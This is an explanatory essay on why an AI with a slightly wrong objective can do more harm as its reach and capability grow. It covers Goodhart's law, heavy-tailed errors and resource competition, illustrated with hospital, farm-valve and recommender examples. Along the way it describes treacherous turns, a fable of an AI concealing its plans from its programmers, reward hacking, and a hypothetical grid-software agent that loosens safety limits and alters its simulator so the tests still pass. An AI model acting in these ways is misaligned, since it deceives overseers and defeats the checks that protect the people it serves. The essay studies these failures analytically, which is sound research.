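# How greater power can worsen an AI whose objective is slightly wrong

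## What it means for an AI to get worse without changing its values

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what the people responsible for them want. Much of it concerns how to extend trust gradually. Developers and employers give a system small tasks, then larger ones if they like the results, as they would with a new employee. This makes sense only if a system's behavior with little authority is a guide to how it will behave with more. The question is whether an AI that behaved well with little authority could behave badly with a great deal of it, even though nothing in the AI has changed.

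The saying that power corrupts describes a change in people, who come to want things they did not want before taking office. The effect of power is easier to isolate in an AI, because its developers can freeze the network (the numbers set by training) so that exactly the same system schedules appointments one year and runs a department the next. If it then behaves worse, a change in the network can't be the cause.

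### Four explanations of bad conduct in power

Suppose a city lets an AI schedule the beds in one hospital, is pleased with the results, and over several years puts the AI in charge of all its hospitals, including admissions, staffing and budgets. If things then go wrong, there are at least four possible explanations.

The AI's values may have changed. Suppose the city kept training the AI on each month's results and had the finance office grade them. After two years, a system that used to spend freely on intensive care might pursue savings instead. Such drift is plausible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models earn high scores without doing what the scores should measure, and reports evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can lead to wider misconduct, including deception.

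An AI may also have bad intentions from the start and wait to act on them. Suppose the AI wanted the hospitals' money all along, to buy computing power for some purpose of its own, and scheduled beds faultlessly because the hospital board could still replace it. Once it runs payroll and purchasing and the board can no longer replace it, it takes the money. Writers on alignment call this a treacherous turn. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, compares this to King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still had a kingdom to give away.

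An AI can also do harm without hiding anything or changing its aim, because greater power gives it more ways to pursue the same flawed objective. Suppose training left the hospital AI aiming to keep down the number of deaths in hospital. If it only schedules patients, it can lower that number only by getting sick people to the right ward sooner, which everyone welcomes. If it also controls admissions and discharges, it can turn dying patients away or send them home, which lowers the number further than good scheduling could.

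Finally, the AI's values may stay the same while a different plan becomes the best way to serve them. When it was a scheduler, the AI consulted the ward doctors about every difficult case, because they knew things it did not and could ignore a schedule they disliked. Overruling them would have failed then. Once it hires the doctors, pays them and controls their equipment, it loses little by overruling them, so it stops consulting them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses such choices by comparing an AI's best "rogue" option, one that gains or keeps power in ways people did not intend, with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the AI's motives, the chance of success and the consequences of failure, and extra power can change the last two while the motives stay the same.

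This section is about the sincere AI with wider options and the AI whose unchanged values come to favour another plan. In both cases, the early good conduct was genuine. An AI that conceals its intent may also keep the same values, but it was never as good as it looked, and power changed only how much of its intent people saw.

### Goal, proxy, reach, authority and capability

"Power" in everyday speech covers several things that come apart in the case of an AI, so a few definitions are necessary.

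The true goal, G, is what the people responsible for the AI want. The proxy, M, is the objective the AI actually pursues, which only approximates the true goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the source of these letters, treats both as functions that assign a number to every possible state of a system. In the hospital case, G measures how well the city's sick people fare, and M rises as the number of hospital deaths falls.

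Reach is the set of outcomes an agent can bring about. Authority is the part of its reach that people have granted through permissions, resources and decision rights. Reach can exceed authority. For example, a hospital AI that has come across an administrator's password can alter records it isn't authorized to change. Capability is how well an agent finds the option within its reach that scores highest on M.

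Reach and capability are easy to confuse because both make an agent more powerful. Suppose a clerk and a minister in the same health ministry are equally clever and well informed. The clerk decides the order in which files go to senior officials, while the minister can close a hospital or change who pays for treatment. They are equally capable, but the minister has far more reach. A brilliant clerk who replaced the first would still control only the order of the files, but might notice that it determines which hospitals get money this year. The first clerk could have affected that outcome too, but didn't realize it. Capability tends to widen reach over time, since brilliant clerks win promotion or persuade ministers, but at any given moment the two are separate. They also differ in how people control them, since people can grant or withdraw authority one permission at a time, whereas a model's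 capability is largely settled when they install it.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favors options with a high proxy score. It rises with reach, because there are more options to choose from, and with capability, because a more capable agent finds options with higher scores. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a threshold. A regulator admits only states whose proxy score is at least some number c, and raising c increases the pressure. An AI exerts far more pressure when it picks the highest-scoring of ten million ways to run a hospital system than when it picks the highest-scoring of ten bed plans. A much weaker AI choosing from the same ten million may settle on an ordinary one.

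Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an alignment wiki, uses inequalities in these terms to state the difference between a sincere AI and a treacherous one more precisely. Let π₁ be the plan that scores highest on M among the AI's early, narrow options, and π₂ the plan that scores highest on M among its later, wider ones. Let G be zero for the world in which nobody runs the AI.

| | People's early forecast of G under π₁ | The AI's own early forecast of G under π₁ | The AI's later forecast of G under π₂ |
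|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere AI, wider options | above zero | above zero | below zero |
| Treacherous turn | above zero | below zero | below zero |

The rows differ only in the middle column, which someone watching the AI behave well early on cannot see. An AI that changes its plan when it gains great power belongs in the upper row, provided it did not foresee the change and was not already waiting for an opportunity.

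One system can move from the upper row to the lower as it grows more capable. In a fable that Arbital uses, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do so only by performing its tasks well. Then it gains control of simple robots and discovers that it can make people smile by tickling them, so the programmers alter its objective to rule that out. Later, with no further change to its objective, it works out that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. It also predicts that the programmers would alter the objective again if they found out, so it behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it. The AI pursues the wrong thing sincerely at first, and starts concealing its plans only when it can model the people correcting it.

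### Goodhart's law

Economists met the underlying problem before AI researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes"; the Reserve Bank of Australia published his conference papers in 1976. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. It still caught on, and in 1997 Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording most people know: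 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Part of the trouble in the monetary case was that, as Goodhart notes, a new system of control gives the people under it reason to change their behavior. An AI choosing among its options can run into Goodhart's law even if nobody reacts. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, and in two of them selection alone causes the harm. If the measure is simply the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest score also favors lucky noise, so the result will on average be worse than its score. Under extremal Goodhart, selection moves the world into states unlike those in which the measure tracked the goal. The other two mechanisms involve interventions that break the causal link between measure and goal, and agents with their own aims who exploit the measure. They write that how much any of this matters depends on how much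 power goes into optimizing the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, places Goodhart's law among the problems of delegation. In these problems, someone hands a task to a more capable successor but cannot fully specify what they want done. According to the survey, a malicious successor would be a problem, but the deeper one is that nobody can yet say exactly what it would take for a successor not to be malicious.

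### Where an AI's objective comes from

Developers train a modern AI system by trial and error rather than writing an objective into it line by line. As Cold Takes describes it, a neural network starts in a random state, attempts a task, gets feedback on how well it did, and strengthens or weakens its internal connections accordingly. After enough rounds it does the task well, though hardly anyone can say how. What the system learns therefore depends heavily on the grading, and the grade is a stand-in for what the developers want.

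Wang and colleagues go through the three usual sources of grades for large language models. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. The quantity that training maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

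where KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. A great variety of human judgement ends up in a single number, and an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise that number without any gain in quality. Feedback from an AI judge is cheaper to collect, but the judge's blind spots become part of the target. Checkable answers, such as programs that must pass a set of tests, look safer. Yet a check on the final answer alone gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning wrapped around it.

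Besides the gap between the true goal and the grade, there is a second gap between the grade and the objective the network ends up pursuing. Training acts on behaviour, and many different objectives produce the same behaviour in the situations that training contains. If the hospital AI never controlled admissions during training, "get patients treated" and "keep the count of hospital deaths low" may have led to the same schedule every time, and no grade could have distinguished them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* concludes from this that AIs will pursue unintended goals by default. The argument about power needs only the weaker assumption that the objective is somewhat wrong in situations that training didn't cover. M stands for the objective the AI actually has, which may differ from the reward the developers wrote down.

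However, a trained network may not explicitly maximize anything, so describing it as having an objective can mislead. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that the misconduct people complain of in current models is more like a reflex than the pursuit of reward, in that the surface behaviour persists without the model adapting it to achieve a longer-term aim. *Context-dependent consequentialism* discusses an AI that pursues a goal in some settings but not in others. Such an AI might choose shrewdly between two experiments but see no reason to break into a server for more computing power, even if it could.

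The argument applies most strongly to AIs that plan, comparing courses of action by their results. An AI that runs on reflex may do something useless or odd when it receives new authority, but it will not search its new options for the highest-scoring one, so wider reach adds much less optimization pressure. Training did select its habits for high scores, but only among the options that training offered. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for agency that involves planning, and expects developers to keep building such agents because they are useful. A proxy M can fairly describe how these agents rank outcomes, even if they contain no such formula.

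### Why the explanation matters for the remedy

If a city fears that its hospital AI's values will drift, it can stop training the system or periodically compare it with its earlier self. It can also look for signs of deceit if it fears concealed intent. Neither precaution would help when the sincere AI receives control of admissions, because the network is the same as before and has nothing to hide. The city might catch the problem by examining how the AI's present objective ranks options it does not yet have. It can also decline to give the AI those options. Carlsmith uses "motivation control" for shaping an AI's motives and "option control" for shaping what it can do. He observes that ordinary good conduct among people depends on a mixture of the two, since parents teach children that crime is wrong and societies also make crime hard to get away with.

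In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith separates the problem of AIs that fake good behaviour from the problem of getting real good behaviour to carry over from situations that are safe to test to situations too dangerous to test. Sincerity makes the second problem easier to work on, because an AI that is not faking does not try to hide how it might fail. Its developers can study similar shifts from one safe situation to another, where they can still correct a mistake.

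## How wider options turn a small error into a large one

Suppose a farm puts an AI in charge of one irrigation valve. The AI hides nothing, and nobody retrains it. Let x be the depth of water it sends to the fields each week, in centimeters. Under its objective every centimeter is worth $1,000 of extra harvest, so in thousands of dollars the proxy is M(x) = x. The farmer wants the harvest itself. The first centimeter does add nearly $1,000, but each one after it adds a little less, and past a certain depth more water damages the crop. In thousands of dollars, the true goal is

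G(x) = x − x²/20

The farmer compared the AI's objective with real harvests only on plots that got between 0 and 1 centimeter. In that range, M and G differ by x²/20, which is at most 0.05, or $50. Harvests vary by more than that for other reasons, so the farmer saw nothing wrong.

### The same objective with a larger valve

The AI's reach is the greatest depth R that the valve can deliver. Since M rises with every centimeter of depth, the AI always opens the valve fully, so x equals R. The farmer then installs larger and larger valves. All values are in thousands of dollars.

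| Reach R | Proxy score M | True goal G | Best G within reach | Regret | Largest gap between M and G within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.75 | 5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | −40 | 5 | 45 | 80 |

G rises at the rate 1 − x/10, which falls to zero at 10 centimeters. A perfectly aligned AI would therefore open the valve fully when R is 10 or less and to 10 centimeters when R is greater, keeping the $5,000 however large the valve became.

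Up to R = 10, the flawed AI does exactly what the aligned one does, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their conduct. Its objective still becomes less accurate as R rises. At 10 centimeters it overstates the water's value by a factor of two, but the choice is still right, because overrating water does no harm while the fields need more of it. After that, every centimeter adds the same amount to M but costs the farmer more than the one before, from $50 for the eleventh to $2,950 for the fortieth.

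The result also depends on how capable the AI is. An AI that set the valve at random between zero and R would earn R/2 − R²/60 on average. At R = 10 that is 3.33, compared with 5 for the capable AI. At R = 15 they both earn 3.75. At R = 40 the random AI loses 6.67 on average and the capable one loses 40.

The hump in these numbers comes from the shape of G, which the trial plots do not establish. G(x) = x + x²/20 would fit those plots just as well, and then enlarging the valve would always help the farm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of steadily strengthening selection, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses only once. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the reward can even fall first and then rise, so an imperfect proxy does not always produce the same shape of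 curve.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimizing a proxy harder first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They built many small simulated worlds, such as grids an agent must cross. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it in varying proportions with a second random reward. They then optimized each proxy harder and harder. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Real proxies are not random mixtures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs in actual AIs, but it does show that the effect is common but not universal.

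Their explanation also works without a curved goal like the farmer's. In these worlds an agent's total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true goal are two directions in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction raises the true goal as well. Eventually it hits a face. It then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true goal.

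### How wrong an objective can safely be

There is a simple limit on the damage. Suppose M and G differ by at most e on every option within the AI's reach. Let a be the option the AI picks and b the one that is best for G. Then

G(a) ≥ M(a) − e ≥ M(b) − e ≥ G(b) − 2e

The first and third steps use the limit on the gap, and the second holds because the AI picked a for its high M. Regret, G(b) − G(a), is therefore at most 2e. The proof doesn't depend on how many options there are or how well the AI searches them. If an AI ran a national economy with an objective accurate to within $50 on everything it might do, the error would cost the nation at most $100.

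The larger valve did harm only because it brought in options on which the objective was less accurate. On the farm, e is R²/20, so it grows from 0.05 to 80 as the valve grows from 1 centimeter to 40. The bound is also loose, allowing a regret of 10 at R = 10 when the actual regret is zero. Regret depends on how much the error differs between the option picked and the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the extreme case, a proxy that overstates every option by the same constant. This proxy ranks the options exactly as the true goal does, so no amount of selection can make it harmful.

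People rarely know the largest error over everything an AI could do. A trial gives them something closer to the average error over ordinary cases, and a small average doesn't offer the same protection. Suppose there are a million irrigation plans and M is exactly right about all but one. M gives that plan the highest score, 10, but the plan would wash away the topsoil, so its true value is −1,000. The average error over all the plans is about 0.001, or one dollar. An AI that looks at ten random plans will find the bad one about once in 100,000 tries, while an AI that searches all million will pick it every time. An objective that is "slightly wrong" on average can therefore be ruinous, though one whose largest error is small is safe at any level of power.

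How much would a designer have to specify to rule out every such plan? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound. They consider an AI that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed proxy over outcomes. They compare it with two baselines: an agent that acts in ignorance, and an agent that skillfully maximizes an arbitrary objective, which they expect to do far worse. Performance below a threshold somewhere between the two counts as catastrophic. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

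(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true goal. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome, and D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome, which takes about D bits, and must then do so again for some 1/p alternatives, because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable.

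One example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens these limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

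The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is safe gives no information about the next. On the farm, by contrast, the harvest at 9 centimeters is a very good guide to the harvest at 9.1. Marklund and colleagues also consider clusters of outcomes with equal value, but the clusters are still independent of one another. The bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In their simplest model, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The bound is then only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. They think specifying even a single outcome could take terabytes. The requirement becomes hopeless only if safe outcomes are rare on something like that scale.

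A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimization. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limited level of optimization pressure does better than acting in ignorance. On the farm, any valve smaller than 20 centimeters is better than leaving the fields dry. The theorem proves that a good level exists but gives no way to find it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

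The farm's AI fails because it moves to depths where nobody had compared its objective with the harvest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. The other three mechanisms they describe are regressional Goodhart, which works through noise, causal Goodhart, which works through interventions, and adversarial Goodhart, which works through other agents.

The regressional kind occurs if the farm waters whichever field has the driest sensor reading, since that field will on average be wetter than its reading indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild, since the field with the driest reading is still the best choice. A correction sometimes helps, as in *Embedded Agency*'s example of a quantity that varies by about 1 and a measurement that is always off by 10, upward or downward with equal chance. Anyone who knows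 this can tell from the reading which way it is off and remove nearly all the noise.

Windmills illustrate the causal kind. A model of wind speeds may correctly show where the wind is strongest, but a company that builds many windmills there will slow the wind. Teachers can cause the same trouble by drilling general test-taking skills, which raises the scores on two tests at once and makes the remaining differences between the two scores less informative. They can also change the grades, which makes the grades useless as a measure of learning.

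The usual example of the adversarial kind is a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Someone who has dealt with the regressional kind, which comes from noise, may therefore think the problem is solved when optimization is still too weak for the others to appear. The extremal kind is especially easy to miss, because the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization.

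Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to the extremal kind. One is a model that is too simple. People fit a straight line or another low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the range they observed, and selection then moves to where those terms are large. This happened on the farm, where the x² term is a twentieth of the straight-line term at 1 centimeter and twice the straight-line term at 40 centimeters.

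The other route is a change of regime, where the relationship changes beyond some boundary. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. Readings near the top of its scale then correspond to more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would suggest. On the farm, suppose an earth bank holds until the water reaches 8 centimeters, then gives way and takes the soil with it. Up to that point, the harvest follows x − x²/20 exactly.

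Careful measurement can reveal the problem in one route but not in the other. An agronomist who measured harvests on the trial plots to within $5 would see the slight curve and could work out that the gains should stop somewhere between 9 and 11 centimeters. But even perfect measurements of those plots would not reveal the bank.

### Picking the best of many uncertain options

In the farm example, the gap between M and G depends only on depth. Often the AI instead faces many separate options, each with a score M equal to its true value G plus some error. Searching more options, or searching them better, amounts to selecting for a higher score. Whether this helps depends on how often very large errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error's distribution.

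Take the mildest case first, where goal and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected goal given a score of m is

m × Cov(G, M)/Var(M) = m/2

because the covariance is 1 and the variance of the score is 2. Half of any high score is luck and the other half is real, so a higher score is always better news. Options in the top hundredth by score have an average true value of 1.9, and those in the top millionth 3.5. An AI that could see the true goal directly would get 2.7 and 4.9. Regret therefore grows from 0.8 to 1.4 while the results keep improving.

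*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains why normally distributed errors do so little harm. Extreme values of a normal quantity are very rare. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred are at least five above it. So an option with a huge score most likely has both a fairly large goal value and a fairly large error. With heavier tails, it most likely has one that is enormous and one that is ordinary, and if errors have a heavier tail than goal values, the enormous one will nearly always be the error.

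The essay outlines two theorems that assume the goal and the error are independent. If the goal has no upper limit and the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the goal's expected value rises without limit as the required score rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the goal's expected value rises at first and then falls back to the average across all options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to training with a KL penalty, which does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

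"Catastrophic" here means only that the selection achieves nothing. One reader objected that this only leaves everyone where they started, so an AI company might take the theorem as proof that it can do no harm. The reply was that the starting point can itself be bad. For a language model, the starting point is the model before alignment training, and for a superintelligent system, a random choice might irreversibly put the world into a random state.

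El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through more combinations. They examine how the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options changes as they keep a smaller and smaller fraction of those options. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero, so that pushing M higher is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that pushing M higher does harm.

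| True goal | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Reaches zero | Rises, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal, independent | Falls slowly toward zero | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
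| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Approaches one | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail, independent | Turns negative | Rises, then falls |
| Never positive, with an exponential tail of bad values | Power law whose tail is thicker where the goal is worse | – | Eventually falls without limit |

Exponential and power-law errors have different effects when the goal lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the error is exponential and averages 0.1. An option with a goal of 1 is then about 22,000 times as likely as one with a goal of 0 to reach any given high score. This ratio stays the same however high the score, so the expected goal levels off at 0.90. Now suppose the error follows a power law and the required score is 1,000. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 999, and one with a goal of 0 needs at least 1,000. With the power law that El-Mhamdi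 and Hoang plot, the first option is only about a quarter of one percent more likely to reach the required score, so a high score gives almost no information about the goal.

The term "weak Goodhart's law" covers quite different situations, including some where optimization is still useful. In the normal example with equal variances, the correlation between score and goal is only about 0.2 among the top millionth of options and keeps falling, which meets the definition of a weak Goodhart's law. Yet the expected goal never stops rising.

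So if the error is independent of the goal, hard selection at worst does no better than no selection. It can do worse only when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so it looks equally harmless everywhere. But very bad options get an enormous overestimate slightly more often than mildly bad ones do. As the required score rises, more of the selected options are very bad, and the expected goal falls without limit. The farm is a simpler example, because M overstates G most at the depths where the harvest is worst.

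There is good reason to expect dependence in practice. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world that contains more models of faces than people. Likewise, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is useful unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, in which case the error is nothing like random noise. The essay accepts that this extremal effect is probably more important overall, but leaves it out to find out whether noise alone could cause trouble.

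Dependence between the error and the goal can cause problems even with light tails. In a counterexample from the same discussion, the goal is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for options whose goal lies between −1 and 1, and the score is exactly right for all others. If every option had the larger error, the expected goal would rise without limit as the score rose, but here it never exceeds 1. The commenter suggests it tends to 0, but the top scores come from options with goals just under 1. Judging the best options more accurately makes the outcome worse, because only mediocre options can then score far above their true value.

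Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that when the goal and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change which kind of Goodhart effect occurs. This is consistent with the counterexample if the effect is judged by correlation, which tends to zero among the top scorers whether or not every option has the larger error. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, they constructed an example in which overoptimization happens at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the error's tail is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses their term "benign Goodhart" for cases where the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimization remains useful.

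El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors can come from feedback between an algorithm and the world it acts on, and they illustrate this by simulating a simple recommender system. Each item is a point on a line, the user says whether they would like the next item further up or down, and the algorithm adjusts by steps whose size the designer chooses. The user's taste shifts toward what they have already seen. The designer's measure of user satisfaction is accurate except that it underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 random step sizes, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true satisfaction was 56,539, but the step size with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, gave a true satisfaction of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard so simple a model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that a measure can correlate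 strongly with the goal across ordinary choices even when the choice it ranks highest is disastrous.

### Whether anyone can locate the turning point in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know beforehand how much optimization is too much. Some gap between proxy and goal is certain, because the stated objective never fully captures what people want and training instills even that objective imperfectly. The theorems about tails imply that the effect of this gap under strong optimization depends on the distribution of large errors. Nobody can work out that distribution, because nobody can write the true goal down mathematically. Maier and colleagues add that the error can grow in any aspect of the world that the objective doesn't constrain, so they regard harmful overoptimization as a plausible default. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

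Maier and colleagues go further than the theorems do when they state that avoiding the strong Goodhart's law requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. An exponential error has a thicker tail than a goal confined between 0 and 1, yet the expected goal only levels off. An independent normal error does no harm to a normal goal, even if the error has the larger variance. Maier and colleagues make a better argument when they remark on aspects the objective leaves free, but it concerns errors that depend on the goal, and most of the theorems they cite assume independence.

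Developers who have no formula for the goal may still be able to tell where pursuing the proxy starts to harm it, just as a farmer with no formula for a good harvest can tell a flooded field from a healthy one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that partial knowledge can be enough. If developers know an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop before the true reward starts to fall. They watch how much proxy reward each further change in behavior brings, and stop when this falls below sin θ times the steepest rate possible. With a limit of 30 degrees, they stop when the gain has dropped to half the steepest rate. In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline in the true reward. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it must be safe for every goal within the angle and not just the real one.

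The farmer faces the same trade. Suppose an agronomist assures him that each centimeter of water lowers the value of the next by at most $200, when the true figure is $100. The farmer then knows that water helps up to 5 centimeters, and if he stops there he gets $3,750, a quarter less than the best harvest. If the agronomist instead wrongly assures him that the limit is $50, the farmer goes on to 20 centimeters and gains nothing over a dry field. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that their own rule has an equivalent weakness, since the outcome can be as bad as with no rule if the real angle exceeds θ. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. Either would be hard to do for situations that neither the data nor the experts have covered.

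Experience with language models gives some reason to think the turning point is predictable in familiar conditions. Wang and colleagues note that in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gap between proxy and true reward grew with optimization in a regular mathematical form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much gain in true reward a given number of human comparisons can support, whatever method turns them into a proxy. If such relationships hold up, developers could calculate roughly how far to optimize before they start. But they would be extrapolating a curve, as the agronomist did from the trial plots, and the calculation would miss a change in the underlying relationship.

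The correlation between proxy and goal is a poor guide to how selective it is safe to be. For one family of heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb. With a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to be choosier than the top 49% of options. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold generally. In two of their cases with the same correlation, above 0.9999, harm starts at around the top 1 in 250 when the goal is evenly spread between 0 and 1, but only at about the top 1 in 4 million when the goal follows a power law. A developer could not work out which case applied by measuring the correlation in ordinary conditions, however exactly.

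Maier and colleagues are therefore right about developers who have only ordinary data and no trustworthy limit on the error outside it. Their remedy has the same problem, because someone must choose the level at which to limit optimization. If the farmer cautiously caps the valve at 2 centimeters, the harvest gains $1,800 instead of the available $5,000. If he caps it at 9, the cap is sensible for the field with the smooth curve but useless for the one where the bank gives way at 8.

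## What powerful optimization does to goods the objective leaves out

The farm's AI controls one quantity and overrates it, but most jobs affect many things people care about. An objective can be right about some of them and leave out the rest. An AI that ranks posts on a social network affects both advertising revenue and how users treat one another, but only the revenue appears in the company's accounts. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gave an early warning that a system that optimizes some variables will often push the others to extreme values. It warned that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" if one of those other variables is something people care about.

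### Goods that compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version of this warning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world with L numbers, one for each good people care about. The true goal G rises whenever any of these goods increases. The goods compete for resources, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Each good has a floor below which it can't fall.

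In the model, people can change the world only through an AI, and they can tell it about only J of the L goods, where J is less than L. The AI's proxy M depends on those J goods and rises with each of them. The AI starts from the current state of the world and changes it step by step toward the highest M that the available resources allow. People know nothing else about how the AI will behave.

The first theorem is that if the AI settles in a final state, every uncounted good is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a counted good. That would raise M, so the AI would not yet have settled. The AI lowers uncounted goods only because they use resources.

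Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. G is the sum of the four goods, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the goods' squares at or below 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

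Suppose in this example that no good can fall below zero, the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the AI raises the two counted goods equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy M | True goal G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

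The best possible total is 20, with every good at 5. The AI passes through that state and keeps going until the total falls to 14.1, which is lower than where it started. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the example, G also rose, leveled off and fell, whichever two goods they put in the proxy.

Before the last step in the table, at (7, 7, 1, 1), diversity and well-being together use only 2% of the budget. The AI takes that 2% as well, which raises its proxy score by 0.14 but leaves people 1.86 worse off overall. An AI that stopped just short of the maximum would have scored almost as well and left people some of every good.

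Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why G rises and then falls in terms of sensitivity, which is how much G increases when a good receives slightly more of the available resources. At the start of the table, adding resources to revenue raises G seven times as much as adding them to diversity. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the ratio is reversed. The proxy therefore includes the right goods to increase at first, and someone who watched only this early stage would see an AI making things better.

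Even the early gains depend on the AI not being wasteful. The basic model allows the AI to destroy a great deal of diversity for a small gain in revenue, and the only safe response to an AI that might do so is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI wastes nothing, optimizing a proxy that includes the most sensitive goods raises G as long as the changes are small enough. One of their remedies, regularly revising the proxy, builds on this result.

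### When a larger budget still helps

In this example the AI can become more powerful in two ways. It can become more capable and get closer to the maximum of its proxy, which does harm after (5, 5, 5, 5). It can also have a larger budget of resources. The table below varies the budget and compares two measures of welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the sum of the four goods. The other measure, added here for illustration, is the smallest of the four.

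| Budget | Best possible sum | Sum the AI delivers | Best possible smallest good | Smallest good the AI delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 14.1 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | 28.3 | 20 | 7.07 | 0 |
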